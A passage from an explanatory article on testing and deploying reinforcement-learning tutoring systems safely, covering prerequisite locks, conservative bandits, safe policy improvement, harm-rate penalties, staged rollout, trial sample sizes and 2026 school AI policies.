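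available concepts = all v such that K(u) ≥ θ for every prerequisite u of v.

Here K(u) is the tutor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the pupil's mastery of concept u. This estimate can come from knowledge tracing. The threshold θ was 0.7 in most of the experiments.

The policy gives each concept a score f and turns the scores into probabilities, leaving out the locked concepts:

chance of v = e^f(v) / (sum of e^f over the available concepts), or 0 if v is locked.

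Suppose the scores are 2 for adding fractions, 1 for common denominators and 0 for equivalent fractions. With everything available, the tutor would choose addition 67% of the time. If the pupil's estimated mastery of common denominators is only 0.6, the chance of addition falls to zero, while common denominators rises to 73% and equivalent fractions to 27%. Further training can raise the score for addition but can't make it available.

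The designer has to know the prerequisites beforehand, but the tutor then has far fewer sequences to explore. Twelve activities have 479 million possible orders, but if they form four topics of three activities, each with a fixed internal order, only 369,600 remain.

The guarantee covers only estimated mastery. If the estimates are accurate probabilities, three in ten pupils who just reach 0.7 don't have the skill. If an exercise has three independent prerequisites, all estimated at 0.7, only 34% of pupils would be ready for it. A threshold of 0.95 would raise that to 86%, but pupils would wait longer. With the knowledge-tracing numbers used earlier, a pupil passes 0.7 after one right answer but needs three to pass 0.95.

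In simulation, adding random errors to the mastery estimates made little difference. A consistent error would be worse, because a pupil who understands fractions but misreads the questions could stay locked out of the next topic for weeks. A teacher therefore needs to be able to unlock it. The researchers also warn that slower learners would have a narrower choice of work for longer.

### What the MC-CPO data show

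*MC-CPO* is also meant to stop a tutor from rewarding activity that teaches nothing. The researchers looked for this in records from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform. In 26.5% of the 340,988 interactions they analyzed, a student answered correctly but the platform recorded no gain in mastery. In XES3G5M, a data set from a Chinese mathematics platform, this happened in 3.1% of 199,605 interactions.

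These figures do not show that a quarter of the work on Junyi was useless. A student may have known the material already, or the platform may wait for several right answers before it records a gain. The researchers also measured mastery with Junyi's own ratings in one data set and a running average of right answers in the other, which could explain much of the gap between them.

To discourage such activity, the method adds three softer limits, on practice without progress, on easy work and on correct answers without a gain in mastery. Training increases a penalty whenever the policy exceeds one of these limits. In simulated courses based on the two data sets, the average mastery gain per session was higher than with ordinary training, by 18.3% for Junyi and 54.0% for XES3G5M.

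No live pupil used these policies, and they often broke the softer limits even in simulation. None of the ten training runs for Junyi stayed within all three, and only two of the ten for XES3G5M did. The 54% is also doubtful because the ordinary tutor's results in the XES3G5M course match its results in an earlier course to every digit the two tables share, even though the earlier course used no real data and had 15 concepts instead of 14. This may be a mistake in the tables, or the real records may have had almost no effect on the simulation. The case for locking exercises rests much more on ordinary teaching sense than on these gains.

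### Staying close to the pupil's level

Benjamin Clement, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed a method that needs no estimate of mastery. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* describes how it measures a child's recent progress on each kind of exercise:

progress = share right in the later half of recent tries − share right in the earlier half.

A child who goes from 25% to 75% correct has a progress score of 0.5. A child who gets everything right or everything wrong has a score of zero, so the tutor moves away from exercises that are far too easy or far too hard. It chooses exercises mostly in proportion to recent progress and picks a fixed share at random.

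An expert specifies which exercises may follow which, and the tutor explores only those that are currently open. When the child succeeds, harder exercises open. If the child gets stuck, a different kind of exercise opens, and a harder one may close for a while.

The tutor keeps separate progress scores for each child, so what it learns from a randomly chosen activity helps the child who did it. This answers much of the objection that early students bear the risk for later ones. But the tutor has to start again with every child and learn from at most a few dozen answers in a single lesson.

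The researchers tested the method with 400 children aged seven and eight in 11 schools around Bordeaux. The children practised paying for objects and giving change. Each class had four groups. One followed a sequence an expert designed, one used the progress method, one used a version that drew on more information about the exercises, and one used no software. The researchers left out a group with purely random exercises because these caused too many errors and teachers would not have accepted them.

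After 40 minutes, the average levels reached were:

| Type of exercise | Expert's sequence | Progress method |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for one object | 5.42 | 2.79 |
| Giving change for one object | 1.66 | 2.01 |
| Paying for two objects | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Giving change for two objects | 0.14 | 1.05 |

The progress method took children to more advanced types of exercise sooner, but none completed the hardest level of the first type, compared with 75% of the children who followed the expert's sequence. These levels are a poor measure of learning because a child can only reach a level that the software offers her. The tests before and after the lesson would be better evidence, but the researchers report only that the children who used any version of the software improved more than those who used none. The tests also left out giving change for two objects, where the progress method had its clearest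 advantage, because that skill was not on the curriculum for that age.

The trial therefore shows that restricted exploration can work in ordinary classrooms, but not that it teaches more than a good fixed sequence. *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues, 2024) later combined the method with some learner choice and reported benefits for performance and motivation. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (2024) lists other variants, including one that accounts for forgetting.

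### A floor on performance

A school can also leave the options open and limit the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website but can never afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue. They mention educational games as another use. Their condition, which has to hold after every student, is

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total expected reward under the baseline.

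Suppose the usual lesson has a pass rate of 70% and α is 0.05. The floor is then 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 passes per student. Every student who gets the usual lesson adds 0.035 to a surplus, which the tutor can spend on experiments:

| Lesson given to one student | Lowest plausible pass rate | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lesson | 0.70 | +0.035 |
| New lesson, nothing known | 0 | −0.665 |
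| New lesson, almost certainly at least 55% | 0.55 | −0.115 |
| New lesson, almost certainly at least 75% | 0.75 | +0.085 |

If nothing is known about the new lesson, the tutor has to assume that everyone who gets it will fail. To stay above the performance floor, it must give 19 students the usual lesson and build up a surplus before it can try the new one on a twentieth, so only 5% of students get the new lesson. If teachers can rule out a pass rate below 55%, that share rises to 23%. An approved menu therefore makes the floor much less restrictive, provided the teachers are right.

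For each student, the algorithm first picks the option that could plausibly be best. It then calculates the lowest plausible total if she gets that option. If that total stays above the floor, she gets the option. Otherwise, she gets the usual lesson.

New results also change how much surplus past tries require. Forty tries of an unknown lesson need the surplus from 760 students given the usual one. Once results show that the new lesson's pass rate is almost certainly at least 55%, the same forty tries need the surplus from only about 130 students. The remaining surplus is enough for about 190 more tries. In practice, reaching that level of certainty takes a while, because the confidence limits have to hold after every student and are wider than those in an ordinary trial.

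The extra regret from the floor is roughly proportional to 1/α, so lowering α from 10% to 5% about doubles it. This extra regret grows very slowly over time. In simulations with a 10% limit, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no floor, but a school with 120 pupils a year may never have enough pupils to reach that point.

The tutor also needs to know how well the usual lesson works. Wu and colleagues show that it can learn this as it teaches, with little additional loss in performance. But *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out that results from the usual lesson, like other recorded data, may provide little information about the alternatives.

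### How much a 5% floor permits

A 5% loss can be large in education. On a test with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 15, it is 3 points, or 0.2 SD, about as much as students lost with GPT Base in Turkey. If the students would have scored 50 without the course, those 3 points are 30% of what the course taught them. A school should therefore apply the floor to students' gains from the course, not to their raw scores. This slows exploration, and the worst case for an untried lesson becomes a negative gain instead of zero, since a student's score can fall.

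The floor protects only the total across students, so individual students can still get a bad lesson. If 1,000 students get a lesson with a pass rate of at least 75%, they add 85 to the surplus. That is enough to let the tutor give 127 other students a lesson that all of them fail. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. One student's success then can't offset another's failure. But the tutor can try a new lesson only if its similarity to known ones already makes a good result likely, so it can make only small changes.

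These rules all concern expected results, but a school might prefer a guaranteed minimum for the results students actually get. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) provides such a guarantee for a baseline with a known, constant reward, but students' results vary too much to fit that assumption. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that even the best possible policy can fall below such a minimum through bad luck.

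Garcelon and colleagues mainly address a problem that arises when each choice affects the next. Suppose a tutor skips common denominators in the second week and returns to the teacher's plan in the fifth. The plan has by then moved on to adding fractions, which the pupil isn't ready for, so going back to the baseline may not restore the surplus.

One proposed solution is to treat a whole course as a single trial and compare the expected totals. Each new student starts afresh, and those who follow the teacher's plan from the beginning add to the surplus as before. Another version, for learning that never restarts, assumes that any policy will eventually lead back to every situation, but a pupil in June can't go back to October. The experiments used invented problems and involved no students.

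### Changing the policy only on strong evidence

Safe policy improvement keeps the existing policy until the data support a better one with a stated level of confidence. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, state the requirement as

probability that the new policy's average result exceeds C ≥ 1 − δ,

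where C might be the average result under the old policy, and δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. To check this, they reweight recorded data as in off-policy evaluation and subtract a margin for error:

lower limit = estimate − √(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / (n − 1)) − 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of records, the variance is that of the weighted results, and M is the largest possible weighted result. The new policy passes if the lower limit is above C.

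Suppose a tutor has chosen by coin toss between two lessons with pass rates of 70% and 55%, for an overall rate of 62.5%. The proposed policy would give everyone the first lesson. If the records show exactly these rates, 1,000 records give a lower limit of 60% on the new policy's pass rate, so the school keeps the coin toss. With 2,000 records, the lower limit is 63% and the school switches. Until then, half of the students keep getting the worse lesson. An ordinary one-sided test would need only about 440 records, but it relies on approximations that this formula avoids.

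As with the Refraction policies, the records used to test a policy must be separate from those used to find it. Long courses are a bigger problem because they can produce very large weights. In the earlier example with six steps and four actions, a matching record had a weight of 4,096. With 2,000 records, the last term of the formula would be about 18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no policy could pass. Kiyohara and colleagues cap the weights, which shrinks the margin but also lowers the estimate.

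The method rarely tries anything new. It was tested on simulated film recommendations in which 200 of the 1,000 films were missing from the records. It almost always met a threshold of 95% of the old system's performance, which other methods sometimes missed by a wide margin, but it hardly ever recommended a new film. A tutor with the same rule would rarely set a new exercise. The proposed remedy is to relax the rule over several releases, using the margin by which earlier releases beat the threshold, much like the surplus in a conservative bandit.

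### Harm that an average hides

None of these rules would detect a policy that helped most students and harmed the rest. Suppose that, compared with the usual exercise, a new one raises six students' scores by 5 points and lowers four others' by 5. The average rises by 1 point. Another exercise that raises all ten scores by 1 point has the same average effect, so training the tutor on averages would not favor it over the first.

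Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a penalty for such harm:

adjusted reward = outcome − β × harm rate.

The harm rate is the probability that an action leaves a person worse off than a reference action would have, among people in the same recorded situation. β is the weight given to the harm rate. With β = 2, the first exercise, which has a harm rate of 0.4, scores 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, while the second scores 1.

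Nobody can observe the harm rate directly, because each student gets only one of the two exercises at a given moment. Suppose a very large trial finds that 70% of students pass with a new lesson and 55% with the old one. Perhaps everyone who would pass with the old lesson would also pass with the new one, so the change harms nobody. Or perhaps 30% would pass only with the old lesson and 45% only with the new one. The trial would give the same results in both cases, however many students took part.

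Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how closely a person's two possible results are related. If both follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

Φ(−gain / σ), with σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two results, and ρ is the correlation between them. For an average gain of 0.15 SD, as in the Taipei trial, the assumption makes an enormous difference:

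| Assumed correlation | Estimated share of students harmed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 1 | 0% |

The researchers recommend trying a range of correlations, but a school would learn very little from a range like this one. Much of the estimated harm is also luck on the day of the test, and the formula gives 50% for two identical lessons unless the correlation is perfect. A related measure in the paper, which counts the size of the loss as well as its frequency, seems more useful for schools but depends on the same assumption.

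The penalty reduced estimated harm in a test on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With β = 3, the harm rate fell from 27% to 12–13%, and the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.3–5.7. The researchers did not test the method on pupils. A school could more simply compare average results within groups it can identify, such as pupils with low pre-test scores. This misses harm to individuals within a group, but in a randomized trial it requires no guess about ρ.

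### When the reward arrives months later

Menus and prerequisite rules restrict the tutor before it has any results, so they don't depend on getting results quickly. They are the only protection here that works fully on the first day of a year-long course. If the expert who wrote them made a mistake, though, it may go unnoticed until the exam.

The progress method from Bordeaux judges exercises by the child's last few answers instead of a later test, so it would undervalue an exercise whose benefit comes late, as would any bandit that relies on quick results. The harm penalty would count such an exercise as harmful if the outcome is the next answer. Using the final exam as the outcome avoids this, but provides only one result per pupil for a whole year of choices.

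A performance floor becomes very restrictive when results arrive late. Wu and colleagues assume that the tutor sees each result before it makes the next choice. If the exam is in June, the tutor has to assume the worst about every experiment until then. With α at 0.05 (a permitted loss of 5%) and nothing known about a new course, a school could try it on six of its 120 pupils a year, so reaching 160 pupils would take 27 years. If teachers could rule out a pass rate below 55%, the school could try the course on 28 pupils a year and reach 160 in about six years.

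Practice scores are a poor basis for the floor, even though they arrive every day. In the Turkish trial, a conservative bandit using them would have treated the higher practice scores with GPT Base as a surplus that allowed further experiments.

Safe policy improvement works better here because the old policy can stay in place until the exam results arrive. But the tutor can then improve only once a year, and each new policy must start with a class it has not been used on before.

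## Moving to real students in stages

A tutor that did well on simulated students and recorded data can still fail with real students, and restrictions on what it may try prevent only some of the harm. *Staged deployment* limits how many students a bad tutor reaches. The tutor has to pass a test before the developer releases it to each larger group.

### Six stages

| Stage | What to measure | Who can stop it | What counts as failure |
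|---|---|---|---|
| Offline checks | Results on several student models and on recorded data | The developer | The policy does worse than baseline instruction under a credible model |
| Expert review | The work the policy would give to typical and unusual students | Any reviewing teacher | A choice that no teacher would defend |
| Consenting pilot | Faults, wasted time, complaints, students quitting | The teacher, or a family for its own child | The tutor doesn't work as designed, or many students quit |
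| Randomized trial of a frozen policy | An exam taken without the tutor | A monitor independent of the company | The results can't rule out a loss above an agreed limit |
| Wider release | Use, dropout and test scores, compared with classes still waiting | The school or district | Scores fall behind those of the waiting classes, or hardly anyone uses the tutor |
| Retraining between terms | The new policy against the old one | The school or district | The new policy does worse |

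Offline checks can catch absurd policies before they are used with any student. While preparing the Taipei tutor, Chung and colleagues trained an alternative learning method with the same reward, and it learned to always set the hardest problems.

For the expert review, teachers should see whole sequences for a few invented students, such as a beginner who gets everything wrong or a girl returning after two weeks of illness. Teachers can spot a missing prerequisite, but they are worse at predicting which kind of help works. A November 2026 evidence review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford describes an experiment with 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints, contrary to what many teachers would expect.

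A pilot with fifty students can reveal that the login fails, that an answer key is wrong or that half the class has stopped using the tutor, but it is too small to measure learning. Walker and colleagues found that students often report better experiences with AI tools that don't improve their learning, so students' enthusiasm is not a good reason to move to the next stage.

The policy must stay frozen during the trial so that the result applies to the tutor later students will get. The University of Maryland ran its trial before offering its assistant to everyone. After a successful trial, the district can add more schools by lottery and compare them with those still waiting.

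Monitoring also has to cover how much students use the tutor, because average test scores are very weak evidence about a tutor that students barely use. LA School Report describes a study of an AI tutoring program in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

The tutor can keep learning from real students through retraining between terms. During the term, it records the results of its choices, which may include a few random ones from an approved menu. The developer trains a new policy in the holidays, repeats the first two stages, and gives the new policy to a random half of the next term's classes while the other half keep the old one. This limits a bad update to half the classes for at most one term.

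### The Taipei trial from pilot to exam

The Taipei project followed most of this sequence, and several of its early problems were technical. The pilot in the summer of 2024 had 52 students at National Taiwan University, most of them older than the pupils the tutor was meant for. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned them to problems of random difficulty or problems chosen by a learning policy, then swapped the groups halfway through for fairness. But faults in the data system kept the policy from updating reliably while students were using it, so the researchers did not treat the pilot as a test of the policy. They rebuilt the platform and used the logs to calibrate their student model.

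That model measures skill by how many serious attempts a student needs to solve a problem. The researchers built simulated students from the records of 37 pilot students, using 27 for training and 10 for testing. The policy earned a reward of 0.94 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.58 for a fixed sequence. The reward measured how closely each problem matched the difficulty the researchers had defined as right for the student's skill, so the simulation could show that the policy did what they intended but not that students would learn more.

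In the simulation, the policy's problems also averaged 2.7 on a scale from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), which an expert reviewer should question because it looks harsh for beginners. But in the real course, the personalized problems were only somewhat harder than the fixed ones and beginners gained the most, so rejecting the policy because of the simulation would have been a mistake.

The course itself ran for five months in 2025, with 1,047 students from ten high schools who had given informed consent. The researchers randomly assigned each student to personalized or fixed problem order and preregistered their main analysis. Teaching assistants had checked every problem. All students had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. The analysis left out 94 students who did not take the exam, 29 flagged for cheating in a single classroom, and the 154 final-year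 students whose tutor started late. The share of students left out was almost the same in both groups, 26.2% with personalized order and 26.7% with fixed order, so there is no sign that the policy drove students away.

Among the remaining 770 students, the personalized group scored about 0.15 SD higher, with a 95% range from roughly 0.01 to 0.30. Including the final-year students changes the range to −0.01 to 0.24, which weakens the evidence of a benefit but still rules out an average loss of 0.02 SD or more.

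The researchers updated part of the policy during the trial. For the first three modules, they predicted each student's learning speed from the pilot data. From the fourth module on, they retrained that prediction on data from the course's own earlier modules, so one student's results could affect which problems another student got. This was a mild form of live training, without deliberately random choices. A school that froze the tutor after the third module would therefore be using something slightly different from what the trial tested.

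The researchers also planned a trial with university students, but delays in connecting the platform to the government's e-learning system kept them from delivering the tutor reliably, and they reported only the high-school results. A district that switched on such a system in every school on the same day would have had these problems in all of them.

### A nine-day trial on a large platform

Schmucker and colleagues gave everybody in the CK-12 platform's biology course randomly chosen, expert-written help from August 2022 to January 2023, without running a small pilot first. They learned a policy from these records and tested it offline on sessions they had held back before using it. From 5 to 13 April 2023, they randomly assigned new biology sessions to the learned policy or to random help, and in June and July they did the same in five other courses.

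The biology results show how well an offline forecast can do when the records come from random choices:

| | Random help | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try right, forecast | 55.1% | 66.4% | 11.3 points |
| Second try right, live trial | 58.5% | 68.3% | 9.8 points |
| Session completed, forecast | 82.0% | 82.7% | 0.7 points |
| Session completed, live trial | 67.6% | 71.2% | 3.6 points |

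The forecast for the second try was close. The forecast for completed sessions was much too low, probably because it estimated the effect of one piece of help at a time, while a student in the live trial could get better help throughout a session. The forecast also left out short sessions, which is one reason its completion rates were higher. An offline check can therefore justify a trial without accurately predicting its result.

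With about 31,000 biology sessions in each group, the margin of error for completed sessions was only about 0.7 points. Few schools could collect that many sessions in a year, let alone in nine days. But random help is a weak comparison. Offline, the researchers compared the learned policy with a simple rule that always showed a paragraph from the lesson. The policy's forecast advantage over that rule was about half its advantage over random help. The students also took no separate exam, and most of the questions tested recall, so the trial can't show whether better help led to lasting knowledge.

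The researchers expanded to other courses less cautiously than the paper suggests. It says that they extended the method after confirming its benefits, but its own dates show that random help in the other five courses began on 19 January, eleven weeks before the biology trial. In a strictly staged expansion, they would have waited for the trial's result.

### How many students it takes to detect harm

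Suppose a school wants an 80% chance of detecting a loss of a given size (statisticians call this 80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If it assigns students individually, it needs

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / loss² ≈ 15.7 / loss²,

where the loss is in SD. Because of the square, detecting half the loss takes four times as many students.

Schools often have to assign whole classes instead, and students in the same class have similar scores because they share a teacher and often a level of ability. Each additional student in the class therefore provides less new information. The number needed grows by a factor of

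1 + (class size − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and ρ at 0.15, a plausible value for test scores, the factor is 4.6.

| Loss to detect | Students per group, assigned individually | Students per group, assigned by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 SD | 115 | 530 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 7,200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 28,900 |

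A single large school could detect a loss of 0.37 SD, the figure from Maryland, if it assigned students individually. Detecting a loss of 0.1 SD by assigning whole classes would take nearly 600 classes, which only a big district or a group of districts could provide. Adjusting for pre-test scores roughly halves the required sample sizes if those scores correlate at 0.7 with final test scores.

Most trials are far smaller. Chung and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT experiments in education in which the typical group had about 36 students. A trial with groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if it is at least 0.66 SD, more than three times the loss GPT Base caused among the Turkish students.

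Low use makes harm harder to detect. If only 15% of students use a tutor and it lowers their scores by 0.3 SD, the average for all students falls by 0.045 SD. Detecting that drop would take about 7,750 students per group, even if students were assigned individually.

For these reasons, "we found no significant harm" is a poor test for release. With 100 students per group, a tutor that lowers scores by 0.1 SD would pass that test about nine times in ten. Instead, the largest acceptable loss should be agreed beforehand, and the tutor released only if the 95% range excludes a loss that large or larger. With a limit of 0.1 SD and 1,570 students per group, a tutor exactly as good as baseline instruction has an 80% chance of passing, while one that lowers scores by 0.1 SD has a 2.5% chance. Because a smaller trial would make an acceptable tutor less likely to pass, the company has a reason to run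 a large one.

### When to stop a trial early

Someone should monitor the results during the trial so that any serious harm from the tutor is found before the final exam. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A monitor who looks at the results five times, each time with the usual 5% threshold, has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding a difference at some point. The monitor therefore needs a stricter threshold at each look, fixed before the trial begins.

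Suppose students start a short course in five waves, each adding 314 students to each group, until each group has 1,570. Two standard rules keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% when the data are checked after every wave. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every check, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule uses a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later.

| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
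|---|---|---|
| Loss that stops the trial at the first look | 0.19 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Loss that stops it at the last look | 0.09 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Chance of stopping at the first look if the true loss is 0.3 SD | 91% | 21% |

Medical researchers often prefer O'Brien–Fleming because it only slightly reduces statistical power at the final analysis. Pocock's rule seems better for harm to students, because under it a large loss nearly always ends the trial after the first wave. An early gain is a weaker reason to stop, because a tutor that raises scores in the first weeks may still leave students unprepared for later topics.

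In a year-long course where everyone starts in September, the monitor can use short tests that students take without the tutor after each unit. With five tests, a threshold of 1% for each keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

Some problems are obvious without statistics. If the tutor gives a student the same exercise for the thirtieth time, the teacher should turn the tutor off for that student. The plan should also cover what happens to students after a trial stops. They will need to return to baseline instruction and will probably need some catch-up lessons, so the school should set aside teaching time before the trial starts.

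### Checking subgroups

A trial large enough to detect harm across the whole school may still be much too small to detect it among the students most at risk. If 5% of students are new to the language of instruction, a trial with 1,570 students per group includes about 78 of them in each. It would probably miss any loss smaller than 0.45 SD among these students.

The Taipei trial has the same problem. For students who already knew some Python, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but the range includes a loss or gain of up to 0.2 SD. A loss of 0.2 SD is also possible in the more selective schools. Final-year students did about 0.06 SD worse with the personalized tutor, but there were so few of them that the true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly 0.4 SD to a gain of 0.25 SD.

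Checking more subgroups doesn't solve this, because with eight separate groups there is a 34% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. The school should name two or three groups in advance, such as weak starters and language learners, and recruit extra students from them. It can also combine results across schools and years. A worrying but uncertain result in one group is a reason to delay release to that group and collect more data, even if everyone else goes ahead.

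### What schools were doing in 2026

Few AI tools go through stages like these before they reach students. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford publication, cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. By November 2026, Walker and colleagues had found 52 strong causal studies among 1,686 papers, up from the 20 that Fesler and colleagues reported in March. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools; the earlier review had found no such studies. This is progress, but the evidence still doesn't show whether any learning gains last.

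The mathematics tutor Goblins is an example of a release that grew without a proper test. According to Goblins, the Deer Valley school district in Arizona first met the company in April 2025 and tried the tutor with five teachers, who were "just blown away". The district rolled it out to 6,000 middle-school students the following school year, and teachers decided who would use it. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

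The students who did more may have been more motivated, as Barshay points out, so the study can't show that the tutor helped. Goblins nevertheless claims on its website that the tutor produces a gain of about 0.24 SD for students who do two problems a week, more than twice the difference Barshay reports.

The district could easily have run a better test by randomly assigning half of the classes to get the tutor in the first year and the other half in the second. With 3,000 students in each half, classes of 25 and the previous year's scores as a pre-test, this test would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.11 SD in either direction.

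Accelerate, the American nonprofit that commissioned the Goblins study, wants to follow it with a randomized trial. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes a series of independent evaluations covering about 21,000 students in fourteen states. The companies and districts agreed to take part before anyone knew the results, and Accelerate promises to publish all of them, including disappointing ones. But the evaluations compare students who used a tool with similar students who didn't, without random assignment. They also cover tools that schools had already adopted, so they are a form of monitoring after release and can't replace a trial beforehand.

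Some districts have acted on AI without waiting for evidence. In September 2026, New York City banned student-facing AI up to eighth grade for the school year, which affects nearly 600,000 students (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). On the same day, Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Miami-Dade, by contrast, has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high schoolers, according to Accelerate. The bans target generative AI, so they may not cover a scheduler that only picks exercises from a fixed list.

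In *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026), parents complain that schools are experimenting on children with unproven technology. The complaint is fair, but giving every high schooler in a district the same chatbot isn't much of an experiment, because there is no comparison group, and a ban for everyone has the same drawback. New York has left room for pilots in some schools, which could produce useful evidence if the city chose the schools at random and tested what students learned. A coalition of parents, teachers and students there objects to the pilots and, as Mills Rodrigo notes, to the lack of metrics for judging AI tools. The second objection is stronger, because without a measure of success no result would count as a failure.

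Many districts may lack the staff to run such tests. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that districts are asking for more resources to use AI safely, and *Schools struggle to measure how much AI experiments are helping* (Gaines, 2026) found that many schools have trouble telling whether AI helps or harms students. A state or a group of districts could run one large trial for all of them, which would also make it easier to enroll enough students.

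### Is staging too slow?

Companies can object that a tutor will be out of date before it has passed every stage. The Taipei project took about a year from the pilot to the graded exams. Its pilot chatbot ran on GPT-4 and its course chatbot on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had newer models by the time the results came out. Evidence about an old version may also be a poor guide to a new one. Accelerate cites a finding by the reviewing organization EdReports that evidence for an established product rarely applies to its recently added AI features.

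Delay can also harm students. If a tutor raises scores by 0.15 SD, everyone who spends the trial year without it misses that gain. This would be a strong argument against waiting if most new tutors worked, but fewer than half of the 31 trials that Chung and colleagues list found a clear benefit. Students lose nothing by waiting for a tutor that has no effect, and waiting protects them from one that sets them back, like GPT Base.

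Much of the delay is avoidable. The biology trial on CK-12 took nine days. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial of the tutor Numi that randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students and tested them a week later. If nearly all of them took the test, a comparison of two equal groups could detect a difference of about 0.07 SD. Trials this short can catch a tutor that does students' thinking for them, but they can't show how missing a prerequisite in October affects a student later.

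A new model doesn't always require repeating the whole trial. Both Taipei groups had the same chatbot, so the trial measured the effect of the problem order, which a better chatbot would not necessarily change. But the order depended partly on a language model that counted each student's serious attempts. Before replacing that model, the developer could run the old submissions through the new one and check whether the counts agree, which would take hours rather than months. If the counts differ, the policy may choose different problems and needs another test.

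A more capable model doesn't remove the main danger either. If students copy answers, as many in the Turkish trial seem to have done, a more accurate chatbot gives them better answers to copy. A school that skips the trial because the model has improved assumes that the model's mistakes caused the harm.

Large platforms would do best to run a randomized comparison with every update. Each new version goes first to a small random share of students while the rest keep the last version that passed, and the share grows as results come in. Every student has a tutor during the test, and the platform can start testing a new version as soon as it passes the offline checks and the expert review. A school can't do this alone, because it has too few students to learn much about one version before the next arrives. It would do better to stay with a tested version for the whole year, provided the company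 agrees to keep that version running.
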